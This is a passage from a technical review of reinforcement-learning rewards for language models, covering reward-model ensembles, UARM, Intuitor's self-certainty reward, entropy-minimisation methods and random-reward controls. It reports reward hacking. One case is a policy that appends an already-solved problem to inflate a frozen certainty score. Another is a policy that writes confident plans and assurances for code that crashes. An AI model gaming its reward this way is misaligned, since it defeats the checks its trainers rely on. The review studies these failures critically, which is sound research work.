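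For answer B and $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 1.38 and the approximation for normal distributions gives a similar 1.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.36, but the approximation gives about −10, far below the lowest score that any of the five models assigned. The approximation can therefore be far too conservative when $\beta$ is small.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient from training as $\beta$, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. This is doubtful, because Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in a PPO run with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues do allow for two separate coefficients, and they note that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be compensating for poorly calibrated uncertainty, but they report no experiments. A variance estimate from five reward models also has a typical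 error of about 71%. For heavy-tailed reward distributions, Hahami and colleagues recommend rules based on the lower quantiles instead.

### Errors that all reward models share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection and found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it. According to the summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), it also found that reward models made better ensembles if they already differed before reward-model training than if they differed only in that training, and that some failures remained exploitable in every member. The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors.

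Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Split the error of each of $J$ reward models into a part $c$ that all of them share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

An error that all the reward models share adds to the error of their mean but not to their disagreement. If five reward models have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their expected disagreement is 0.8 and the error of their mean has a variance of 0.2. Adding a shared error with a variance of 1 raises the variance of the mean's error to 1.2 but leaves the expected disagreement at 0.8. Averaging the five models then reduces the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent models would.

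An error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores alone. If they all overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, just as detecting hacks requires evidence from outside the verifier. A second reward model of a similar kind is a poor source of that evidence because it may share the error.

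### Reward-model uncertainty in GRPO

GRPO makes unreliable scores more harmful because each rollout's advantage depends on the scores of all the others in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8.0. A long one, full of bold type and repeated buzzwords, scores 20.0, although the reward model has little basis for judging such an odd response. The high score raises the group's mean to 9.0, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Training then makes the good answer less likely. Without the outlier, the mean would have been about 5.3 and the good answer's advantage would have been positive.

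GRPO needs to weight each score by its reliability when it computes the group's mean and spread. Shrinking the bad answer's advantage afterwards would not fully repair the damage, because the good answer's advantage would still be −0.15.

Pan and colleagues' Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM) measures reliability with a single reward model. The model predicts several quantiles of the reward, such as the values below which it should fall 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, instead of one score. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the training loss is the size of the error multiplied by $\tau$ if the prediction is too low and by $1-\tau$ if it is too high. At the 90% quantile, a prediction that is too low therefore adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up to the right level. UARM uses the median as the reward and the width of an interval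 around the likely values as the uncertainty. Pan and colleagues then use separate rated responses to determine how wide the intervals must be to contain the true rating with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

During GRPO, UARM treats a wide interval as a sign of noise. It splits the variation in a group's rewards into signal and noise, and weights each rollout by its reliability so that uncertain rollouts have less influence on the advantages. It does this without having to run several reward models. Pan and colleagues report that UARM improved the reward model's calibration, reduced exploitation of its errors and produced better policies than standard GRPO on three preference data sets (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF).

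The intervals' coverage guarantee assumes that the policy's rollouts resemble the responses used to set the interval widths. Overoptimisation moves the policy away from such responses, so the stated coverage is least certain when the uncertainty estimate matters most. The intervals may still widen on unfamiliar text, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they will.

All these methods use the scorer's uncertainty, not the policy's. A policy can be certain of an output on which the reward models disagree, and during training one kind of uncertainty can rise while the other falls. When Coste and colleagues ran PPO on the mean reward of an ensemble trained on noisy labels, disagreement among its members grew about 2.5-fold as the policy changed. When they penalised disagreement by subtracting the ensemble's variance from the reward, it rose by only about 20%.

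The policy's own certainty does not limit overoptimisation in this way. It tends to grow for whatever outputs training has favoured, and training on certainty alone can end in collapse. In Moya and colleagues' N40 runs, about 97% of the final responses were hacks. Each prompt had a single fixed hint, so every copy of the prompt contained the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among the policy's responses would usually have selected that answer.

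## The Intuitor experiments with self-certainty as the only reward

Intuitor trains a language model using only the self-certainty of the policy's own rollouts as the reward, so it needs no reward model, answer key or test suite. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, first released in May 2025, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF), to distinguish it from training on human feedback or verifiable rewards. Three of the five authors had already proposed self-certainty as a way to pick the best of several answers.

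Zhao and colleagues wanted an alternative to outside rewards because human preferences are expensive to collect and verifiable rewards need known answers or tests for every new subject. Both may be unavailable for problems that people cannot check. A model is usually less certain when a question is unfamiliar, so they expected a reward for certainty to favour reasoning that the model itself can follow. They acknowledge that this assumes the model already knows enough about the subject for its certainty to be informative.

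### From certainty to updates

Intuitor is GRPO with self-certainty as the reward instead of a score against an answer key. For each problem, it samples a group of rollouts and computes the self-certainty of each. It then normalises these scores within the group and updates the policy as GRPO normally does, with a KL penalty.

Suppose four rollouts have self-certainty scores of 18, 20, 22 and 24. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the most certain rollout is the only wrong one, an answer key would lead to very different updates:

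| Self-certainty | Answer | Advantage in Intuitor | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Right | −1.34 | +0.58 |
| 20 | Right | −0.45 | +0.58 |
| 22 | Right | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 24 | Wrong | +1.34 | −1.73 |

Intuitor gives its largest boost to the wrong answer and makes two of the three right answers less likely. Nothing later in the algorithm corrects this, so the policy will tend to be more certain of the wrong answer on its next attempt at the problem.

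Training can still work if such cases are in the minority. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_G$, the advantage of a rollout is its average difference from every rollout in the group, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G\,\mathrm{std}(s)} \sum_{j=1}^{G} (s_i - s_j).$$

An update is therefore a sum of pairwise comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues measured other models, self-certainty ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question about 62% of the time. At that rate, updates would favour wrong answers on many individual problems but right answers on average.

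The formula is also why GRPO can turn tiny differences in certainty into large updates. Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged, so a group with almost no variation in certainty moves the policy as much as any other.

A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, produces no update when all the rollouts in a group get the same score. With seven rollouts and a 90% chance of success on each, this happens in about 48% of groups. At a 99% chance, it happens in about 93%. Training with this reward therefore slows down as the policy masters the problems. Self-certainty scores are almost never exactly equal, so Intuitor keeps making full-size updates until the learning rate falls or the run ends.

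### Whether Intuitor matches GRPO

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, open models from Alibaba with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both were base models, trained to predict text but not fine-tuned as chat assistants. They were trained on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with seven rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005. (The paper's list of training settings gives 0.0005, but the reported results are from the run at 0.005.) Each update used 128 problems, or 896 rollouts, and a run lasted 58 updates, about one pass through the problems. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the same models with ordinary GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They later repeated the experiment with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

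They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The figures are the share of problems solved:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 |
| 3B, GRPO with answers | 0.826 | 0.636 | 0.085 |
| 3B, Intuitor | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 |
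| 7B, before training | 0.549 | 0.612 | 0.017 |
| 7B, GRPO with answers | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.200 |
| 7B, Intuitor | 0.874 | 0.730 | 0.200 |
| 14B, before training | 0.751 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| 14B, GRPO with answers | 0.917 | 0.764 | 0.295 |
| 14B, Intuitor | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.294 |

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that Intuitor "matches" GRPO on mathematical benchmarks, but for the 3B model "comes close to" would be fairer. Intuitor achieved 78% of GRPO's gain on GSM8K and 74% on MATH500, and the paper's discussion of results describes it as slightly worse overall. On MATH500 the gap is 12 problems, less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K it is about 45 questions, or a little more than two standard errors. These errors do not include the variation between training runs, which could be larger. The 3B result is still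 notable because Intuitor is trained without correct answers.

The 14B results do support the claim that Intuitor "matches" GRPO. At 7B, Intuitor scores far higher than GRPO on GSM8K, but the comparison looks unreliable. The GRPO-trained 7B model scored 0.723, lower than the GRPO-trained 3B model's 0.826, and the untrained 7B model also scored lower than the untrained 3B model. Larger models of the same family should be better at grade-school arithmetic, so these scores probably reflect problems with the prompt or the answer format. Zhao and colleagues describe the settings for the larger models as a first, untuned trial.

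### The advantage in programming

Programming is where the 3B model trained with Intuitor did best relative to GRPO. It had trained only on mathematics, yet its LiveCodeBench score rose from 0.093 to 0.153, while GRPO's fell slightly. This advantage depended heavily on the KL penalty:

| KL coefficient in Intuitor (3B) | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.598 | 0.081 |
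| 0.0001 | 0.793 | 0.616 | 0.090 |
| 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 |
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.618 | 0.130 |

With no penalty, or a very weak one, Intuitor did no better on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model. The mathematics scores hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a critical safeguard because Intuitor gets no outside feedback on its responses. Of the four coefficients tested, the main comparison used the one that gave the highest LiveCodeBench score. Zhao and colleagues report this sweep only for Intuitor, so it is unclear how much GRPO would have gained from a similar search.

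Some of the improvement came from the model starting to attempt the problems. Before training, the 3B model answered one LiveCodeBench problem with only the placeholder comment from the prompt instead of a program. It did the same after 10 and 20 updates with Intuitor, then wrote a full but incorrect program after 30 updates and a correct one after 40. The sample outputs from the model trained with GRPO include the same placeholder and a refusal to help. A model that returns a placeholder may still be able to program, so the LiveCodeBench scores reflect both programming skill and how often the model attempts a program.

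The 3B model's score for following general instructions also rose, from 3.72 to 7.10 on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers. Intuitor did better than GRPO under the same settings. This fits the idea that the certainty reward taught the base model to respond in a more orderly way, whatever the subject.

### Fast gains and the 1.5B model

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models after only ten updates, when each had seen 1,280 problems:

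| Model after ten updates | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| 1.5B, GRPO with answers | 0.081 | 0.296 |
| 1.5B, Intuitor | 0.152 | 0.368 |
| 3B, before training | 0.673 | 0.544 |
| 3B, GRPO with answers | 0.758 | 0.596 |
| 3B, Intuitor | 0.811 | 0.618 |

Intuitor was ahead in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a continuous score based on every token may guide early learning better than a single mark of right or wrong. Another possible factor is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong. If the 1.5B model had a 9% chance on every problem, all seven rollouts would be wrong in about 52% of groups. If the 3B model had a 54% chance on every problem, only about 2% of groups would be all right or all wrong. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes such groups more common, but this explanation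 still fits the smaller model better.

With Intuitor, the 3B model made all its measurable gains in mathematics within the first ten updates. It scored 0.811 on GSM8K and 0.618 on MATH at that point, and 0.792 and 0.612 after the remaining 48 updates, though these small declines could be noise. GRPO, which uses an answer key, continued to improve over the same period, from 0.758 to 0.826 on GSM8K and from 0.596 to 0.636 on MATH. With both methods, accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench kept rising after MATH500 accuracy had levelled off.

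Before training, the 1.5B model could not handle prompts in a chat format and often produced repetitive nonsense, so it scored below 10% on every task that used that format. Training with Intuitor sharply reduced the nonsense and shortened the responses. The model's initial score of 0.002 on grade-school arithmetic is therefore a poor measure of how much arithmetic it knew, and the rise to 0.152 in ten updates more plausibly reflects a change in how it responded than in what it could work out. GRPO produced a similar but somewhat slower improvement.

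The success of certainty as a reward here is still informative, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a certainty reward could have encouraged it. Kang and colleagues had found that self-certainty is less prone than perplexity to favour repetitive text, and the 1.5B run is consistent with that finding, at least for the kind of nonsense this model wrote.

Intuitor worked less well on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The base version stayed near zero on MATH, probably because it too could not handle the chat format. The instruction-tuned version improved steadily during training, but it gained less on other benchmarks than the Qwen models did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that if a model lacks the necessary knowledge, training with Intuitor can collapse immediately or after a brief improvement.

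### Longer explanations

Intuitor also led the 3B model to write longer responses. The model often reasoned in ordinary language before giving a program or a formatted answer, even when the prompt asked for the reasoning inside the format. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to write explanations that it can understand better, since a clear plan makes the following steps easier to predict.

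However, explanations can raise average certainty without improving the answer. One sample problem asks for the number of passengers over 60 in a list. The model trained with Intuitor wrote a four-step plan followed by a short function, and the model trained with GRPO wrote the same function with no plan. In another sample, from the end of a 50-update run on programming problems, the policy wrote a five-step plan, a program to count types of terrain on a map, and an explanation of each function, then said the code should solve the problem. The program would crash on the first region of the map because it tries to unpack a single number as if it were a list of four. One sample does not show how common such failures are, but self-certainty rewards predictable text such as plans and assurances whether or not the program runs.

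### Scoring with a frozen copy or the current policy

To test whether the policy could exploit self-certainty, Zhao and colleagues varied which model computed it. In offline scoring, self-certainty is computed from the next-token distributions that a frozen copy of the starting model gives for each rollout. Online scoring, which Intuitor normally uses, takes these distributions from the current policy instead. This test used smaller updates of 224 rollouts each.

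With the frozen scorer, after about 100 updates the policy learned to answer the question and then append another, already solved problem. Response length jumped and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. With the online scorer, length and accuracy stayed stable.

Appending predictable text raises self-certainty because the score is an average over tokens. If a 400-token solution averages 18 and the model appends 400 tokens that average 24, the whole response scores 21, although the solution has not changed. In the group of four above, this would lift the least certain rollout from the bottom to the middle. Accuracy may have collapsed because the checker took the appended problem's answer as the final one.

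A frozen scorer is a fixed proxy reward, just like the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the policy can search for text that it overrates. Online scoring is a less familiar case. If $s_\theta(y)$ is the self-certainty of output $y$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big].$$

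The first part changes which outputs the policy writes, while the second changes how certain the policy is of a given output. GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it uses only the first part. The policy can still become more certain of a given output, because making sampled tokens more probable also concentrates the distributions used to compute later scores.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the stability of online scoring to the reward changing along with the policy. This could help by reducing the advantage of a trick such as appending easy text. Under the frozen scorer, easy text scores 24 and a typical solution 18 throughout training. Under the online scorer, training might raise the typical solution to 23, leaving much less to gain from the trick. But normalisation removes the absolute size of differences, so the smaller gain would still matter if the other differences within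 the group had also shrunk.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect MATH500 responses with a Mann–Whitney test, which measures how consistently one group of values ranks above another. Certainty had risen in the policies trained with either method, so a rise is not by itself a sign of exploitation. Self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses most clearly in the Intuitor policy. However, the comparison pools answers to different problems, so it does not show that certainty had become better at ranking answers to the same problem.

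### How long the policy stayed stable

The frozen scorer caused no visible trouble for roughly 100 updates, and the main Intuitor runs ended after 58. The main runs used four times as many rollouts per update, so these counts are not directly comparable. Even so, the frozen scorer might well have seemed safe if its test had stopped after 58 updates. The test also doesn't show whether the online scorer would have stayed stable if training had continued. It shows only that online scoring stayed stable for longer than frozen scoring under the same conditions, which is a much weaker finding than Zhao and colleagues' heading that online self-certainty "prevents reward exploitation".

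The learning rate schedule also makes training more likely to look stable at the end. In the main runs, the learning rate rose briefly and then fell along a cosine curve towards zero by the last planned update. The final updates therefore barely change the policy, regardless of the reward. A flat accuracy curve at the end of such a run could mean that the reward is safe or that training has almost stopped.

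Online scoring does not always prevent collapse. When Zhao and colleagues used it with their original settings to train the larger 7B and 14B models, the models' behaviour collapsed at the very start of training. Before any training, the 7B model already tended to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and Intuitor strengthened this tendency. The smaller model had developed a very similar habit under the frozen scorer.

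To stabilise the larger models, they simplified the prompt, cut the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and sampled more rollouts per problem. The KL coefficient was also higher, at 0.01. They report that the 7B model improved briefly and then got worse at the higher learning rate, and that lowering the rate prevented this.

A lower learning rate may only postpone the decline. The 7B run had 117 updates at a peak rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and the 3B run had 58 at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak rate gives a rough measure of how far training can move a policy, and by that measure the stable 7B run went only about two-thirds as far as the 3B run. Training would have to continue well beyond one pass through the problems to show whether a lower rate prevents the decline or delays it. He and colleagues later studied longer runs, in which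 certainty rewards eventually degraded the policy.

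## Low entropy as the reward, and tests against random and format-only rewards

Around the time of Intuitor's release in May 2025, three other groups published certainty rewards based on entropy or probability. All three reported large gains in mathematics without using correct answers. One group also trained its models with a reward that ignores certainty and got between a third and two-thirds of the same gain. Other researchers then found that even random rewards can greatly raise the scores of some models.

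### RENT, EM-RL and RLSC

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, named their method RENT, short for Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization. It rewards a rollout of $n$ tokens for low average token entropy:

$$r = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H(p_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U) - \log V.$$

The constant $\log V$ disappears when GRPO normalises the rewards. Intuitor's self-certainty is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped.

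Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question and trained a separate policy for each of five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, 83 problems from the AMC (a high-school competition), the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the science questions of GPQA. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions. On the other four, they tested each policy on the questions it had trained on. These four scores therefore do not measure whether the policy would do better on new questions, although the reward does not use the correct answers and they present the method as a way to adapt a model to the questions at hand.

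The paper also compares nine ways of choosing which tokens to measure. Before training, certainty over the last part of a response tracked accuracy best, and certainty over the first part tracked it much less well. Certainty over the final answer's tokens alone tracked accuracy poorly, although the paper's introduction singles out those tokens as especially informative. A likely reason is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the policy writes it, so the policy is nearly certain of those tokens whether they are right or wrong.

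Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two similar rewards under the name EM-RL. One is the negative token entropy of a rollout and the other is its log-probability. Both are sums over tokens instead of averages, which favours short rollouts. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 unlabelled mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy on five benchmarks:

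| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 42.1% |
| EM-RL, log-probability | 41.6% |
| EM-RL, token entropy | 42.9% |
| EM-FT | 40.2% |

EM-FT lowers entropy by differentiating it directly, so it uses the part of the gradient that Intuitor's GRPO updates leave out, and it gained almost as much. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to stop the reinforcement-learning runs early. If they validated on accuracy, as is usual, the procedure needed some correct answers. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, and minimising entropy did not help on a task about individual people's values, where the model's certainty is a poor guide to quality.

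RLSC, from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, rewards the probability of the whole output. It maximises

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent rollouts are identical. For three possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $F$ is 0.38. It reaches 1 only if the policy always writes the same output. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions for 10 or 20 updates. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500, and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 itself, a difference of four problems.

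Certainty may have had little to do with these gains. RLSC's algorithm raises the log-probability of each sampled output with weight $\pi(y \mid x) + \alpha$, and Li and colleagues report that a small $\alpha$, such as 0.1, improves the results. But a 300-token output whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Adding 0.1 to numbers that small gives all such outputs practically the same weight, however certain the policy was of them. If the outputs come from the current policy, equally weighted updates cancel on average:

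$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0.$$

For long outputs, the updates would then consist mostly of sampling noise.

### How much of RENT's gain needs certainty

Models can lose marks on benchmarks simply by putting a correct answer in the wrong format. To rule this out as the explanation for RENT's gains, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model again with a format-only reward, which is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The averages over the five benchmarks are:

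| Model (instruction-tuned) | Untrained | Format-only | RENT | Format-only gain as a share of RENT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.206 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.363 | 0.379 | 0.396 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.477 | 0.499 | 0.521 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.577 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.531 | 0.577 | 0.601 | 65% |

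RENT had the higher average on every model and won 25 of the 30 individual comparisons. The paper concludes that RENT teaches more than formatting, which seems right for the questions it trained on. But much of the improvement over the untrained models doesn't depend on certainty.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they also ran a control that gave each rollout a reward of 0 or 1 at random:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
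|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.502 |
| Format-only | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.458 | 0.156 | 0.338 | 0.528 |
| Random | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.342 | 0.528 |
| RENT | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.518 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.577 |

About a third of RENT's gain therefore appears without any certainty signal. Nearly half (46%) of the rest comes from AIME, where RENT leads both controls by 0.114, or between three and four of the 30 problems. Averaging many sampled answers reduces the noise in each problem's score, but it does not make 30 problems representative of mathematics. Without AIME, the average score is 0.601 for the untrained model, 0.621 with either control and 0.654 with RENT. RENT's reported lead over a reward for agreeing with the majority answer also depends on AIME, because the majority reward is very slightly ahead on the other four benchmarks,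 at 0.656.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the format-only reward scored 0.086 on AIME and RENT scored 0.082. This difference is about an eighth of a problem, too small to show that format training is better, but RENT's large AIME advantage on Qwen2.5-7B did not carry over to Llama.

Only GSM8K tests the models on unseen questions. Mistral-7B improved from 0.381 to 0.492 with RENT, but only to 0.393 with the format-only reward. On the other five models, the two rewards ended within about one percentage point of each other, and the format-only reward was ahead on three. Some of these models had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.745 and reached only 0.748 with RENT. Almost all the evidence that RENT helps more than the format-only reward on unseen questions therefore comes from Mistral-7B.

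It is also odd that the format-only and random runs agree to within 0.004 on every benchmark. A random reward contains no information about format, so better formatting can't be the whole explanation unless training improves it regardless of the reward. The cause may be something the two runs shared, such as how the researchers chose which stage of training to report.

### Random and wrong rewards on Qwen models

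Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested such controls on ten models. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and changed only the rule that gives a rollout a reward of 1 instead of 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500. After 300 updates it had gained:

| Rollouts that receive a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
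| Those matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Each rollout with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Those containing a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues took the wrong answers from questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong. They suggest that many were close enough to the truth that rewarding them also rewarded largely correct reasoning. This can't explain the effect of the random reward, which doesn't depend on the response.

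The random-reward run ended at 70.8% on MATH500. EM-RL's token-entropy version also scored 70.8% with the same model, and RLSC scored 72.6%. The groups used different prompts and training data, so the comparison is rough, but a score of about 70% for this model on this benchmark is not evidence that certainty is a useful reward.

The Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Even among Qwen models, smaller ones were less likely to benefit from random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems date from after the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

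Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the output (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half the observed gain.

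Other experiments support this explanation. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from responses that contained Python, the reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still worked under the same restriction, so training can amplify habits other than code reasoning. Shao and colleagues also mention a decline in repetition.

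### Whether clipping turns noise into a signal

Random rewards should not favour any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a rollout with code is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one, and the updates cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Let $\rho$ again be the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one, and let $\mu$ be a positive constant that reflects the typical size of the advantages. Under random rewards, the expected update for the token is

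$$\mu \times \begin{cases} +\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon < \rho < 1+\epsilon, \\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

Above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so on average updates push the probability back down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens. Both limits are proportional to the token's original probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it can easily exceed, while one that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for very common ones, which shifts probability towards what the policy already preferred.

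When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain over 650 updates. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. However, the runs without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some improved a lot by chance.

If this account is right, random rewards also sharpen the policy. Comparing a certainty reward with random rewards would then show what the certainty reward adds beyond the side effects of GRPO, but not the full effect of making a policy more certain.

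Clipping is unlikely to explain all the gains from random rewards. RENT's settings for AMC and AIME make only one update per batch of questions. If each batch was used once, the policy being updated is the same one that generated the rollouts, so $\rho$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. Yet random rewards raised AMC from 0.423 to 0.459 and AIME from 0.110 to 0.156 in RENT's control, which changed only the reward.

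Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also dispute the clipping-bias explanation. They derive an upper bound on clipping's contribution and conclude that the contribution is too small for the policy to learn anything useful from it. They agree that clipping lowers entropy, but find that lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

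### The contamination dispute

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) proposed that Qwen2.5 models had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. If a model had memorised solutions, training on random rewards could raise its score by making those solutions easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues also tested RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated problems that the models could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards brought steady gains beyond what the base model could already do.

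Contamination would be a particular problem for certainty rewards. A model tends to be unusually certain of text it has memorised, and a memorised solution to a benchmark problem is usually right. Certainty would therefore predict correctness better on leaked problems than on new ones.

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well, which is evidence that contamination is not the only cause. The Llama result is the more independent of the two, because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the way random rewards mislabel right and wrong rollouts, and to how strong the model already is. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harm it.

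*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026) most directly tests whether memorised benchmark problems explain the gains from certainty itself. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data strictly filtered to remove benchmark material, then minimised the model's entropy on a single unlabelled problem for about ten updates. It reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming. If the filtering worked, memorised test problems can't explain those gains, but better formatting or some other habit that becomes more common as a model grows more certain still could.

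An experiment with raising entropy weakens the case for certainty. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses a run that raised the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without rewarding any answers. The model's MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points, compared with 26.8 points under RLSC, which is meant to make the policy more certain. An early gain on this model therefore does not require greater certainty. Agarwal and colleagues point out that training only for higher entropy eventually collapses, so the two directions do not stay equivalent for long.

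*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Contamination and amplified habits can also both contribute, since a model that has seen many worked solutions in Python will have learned both the solutions and the habit of using Python.

### What a fair control must include

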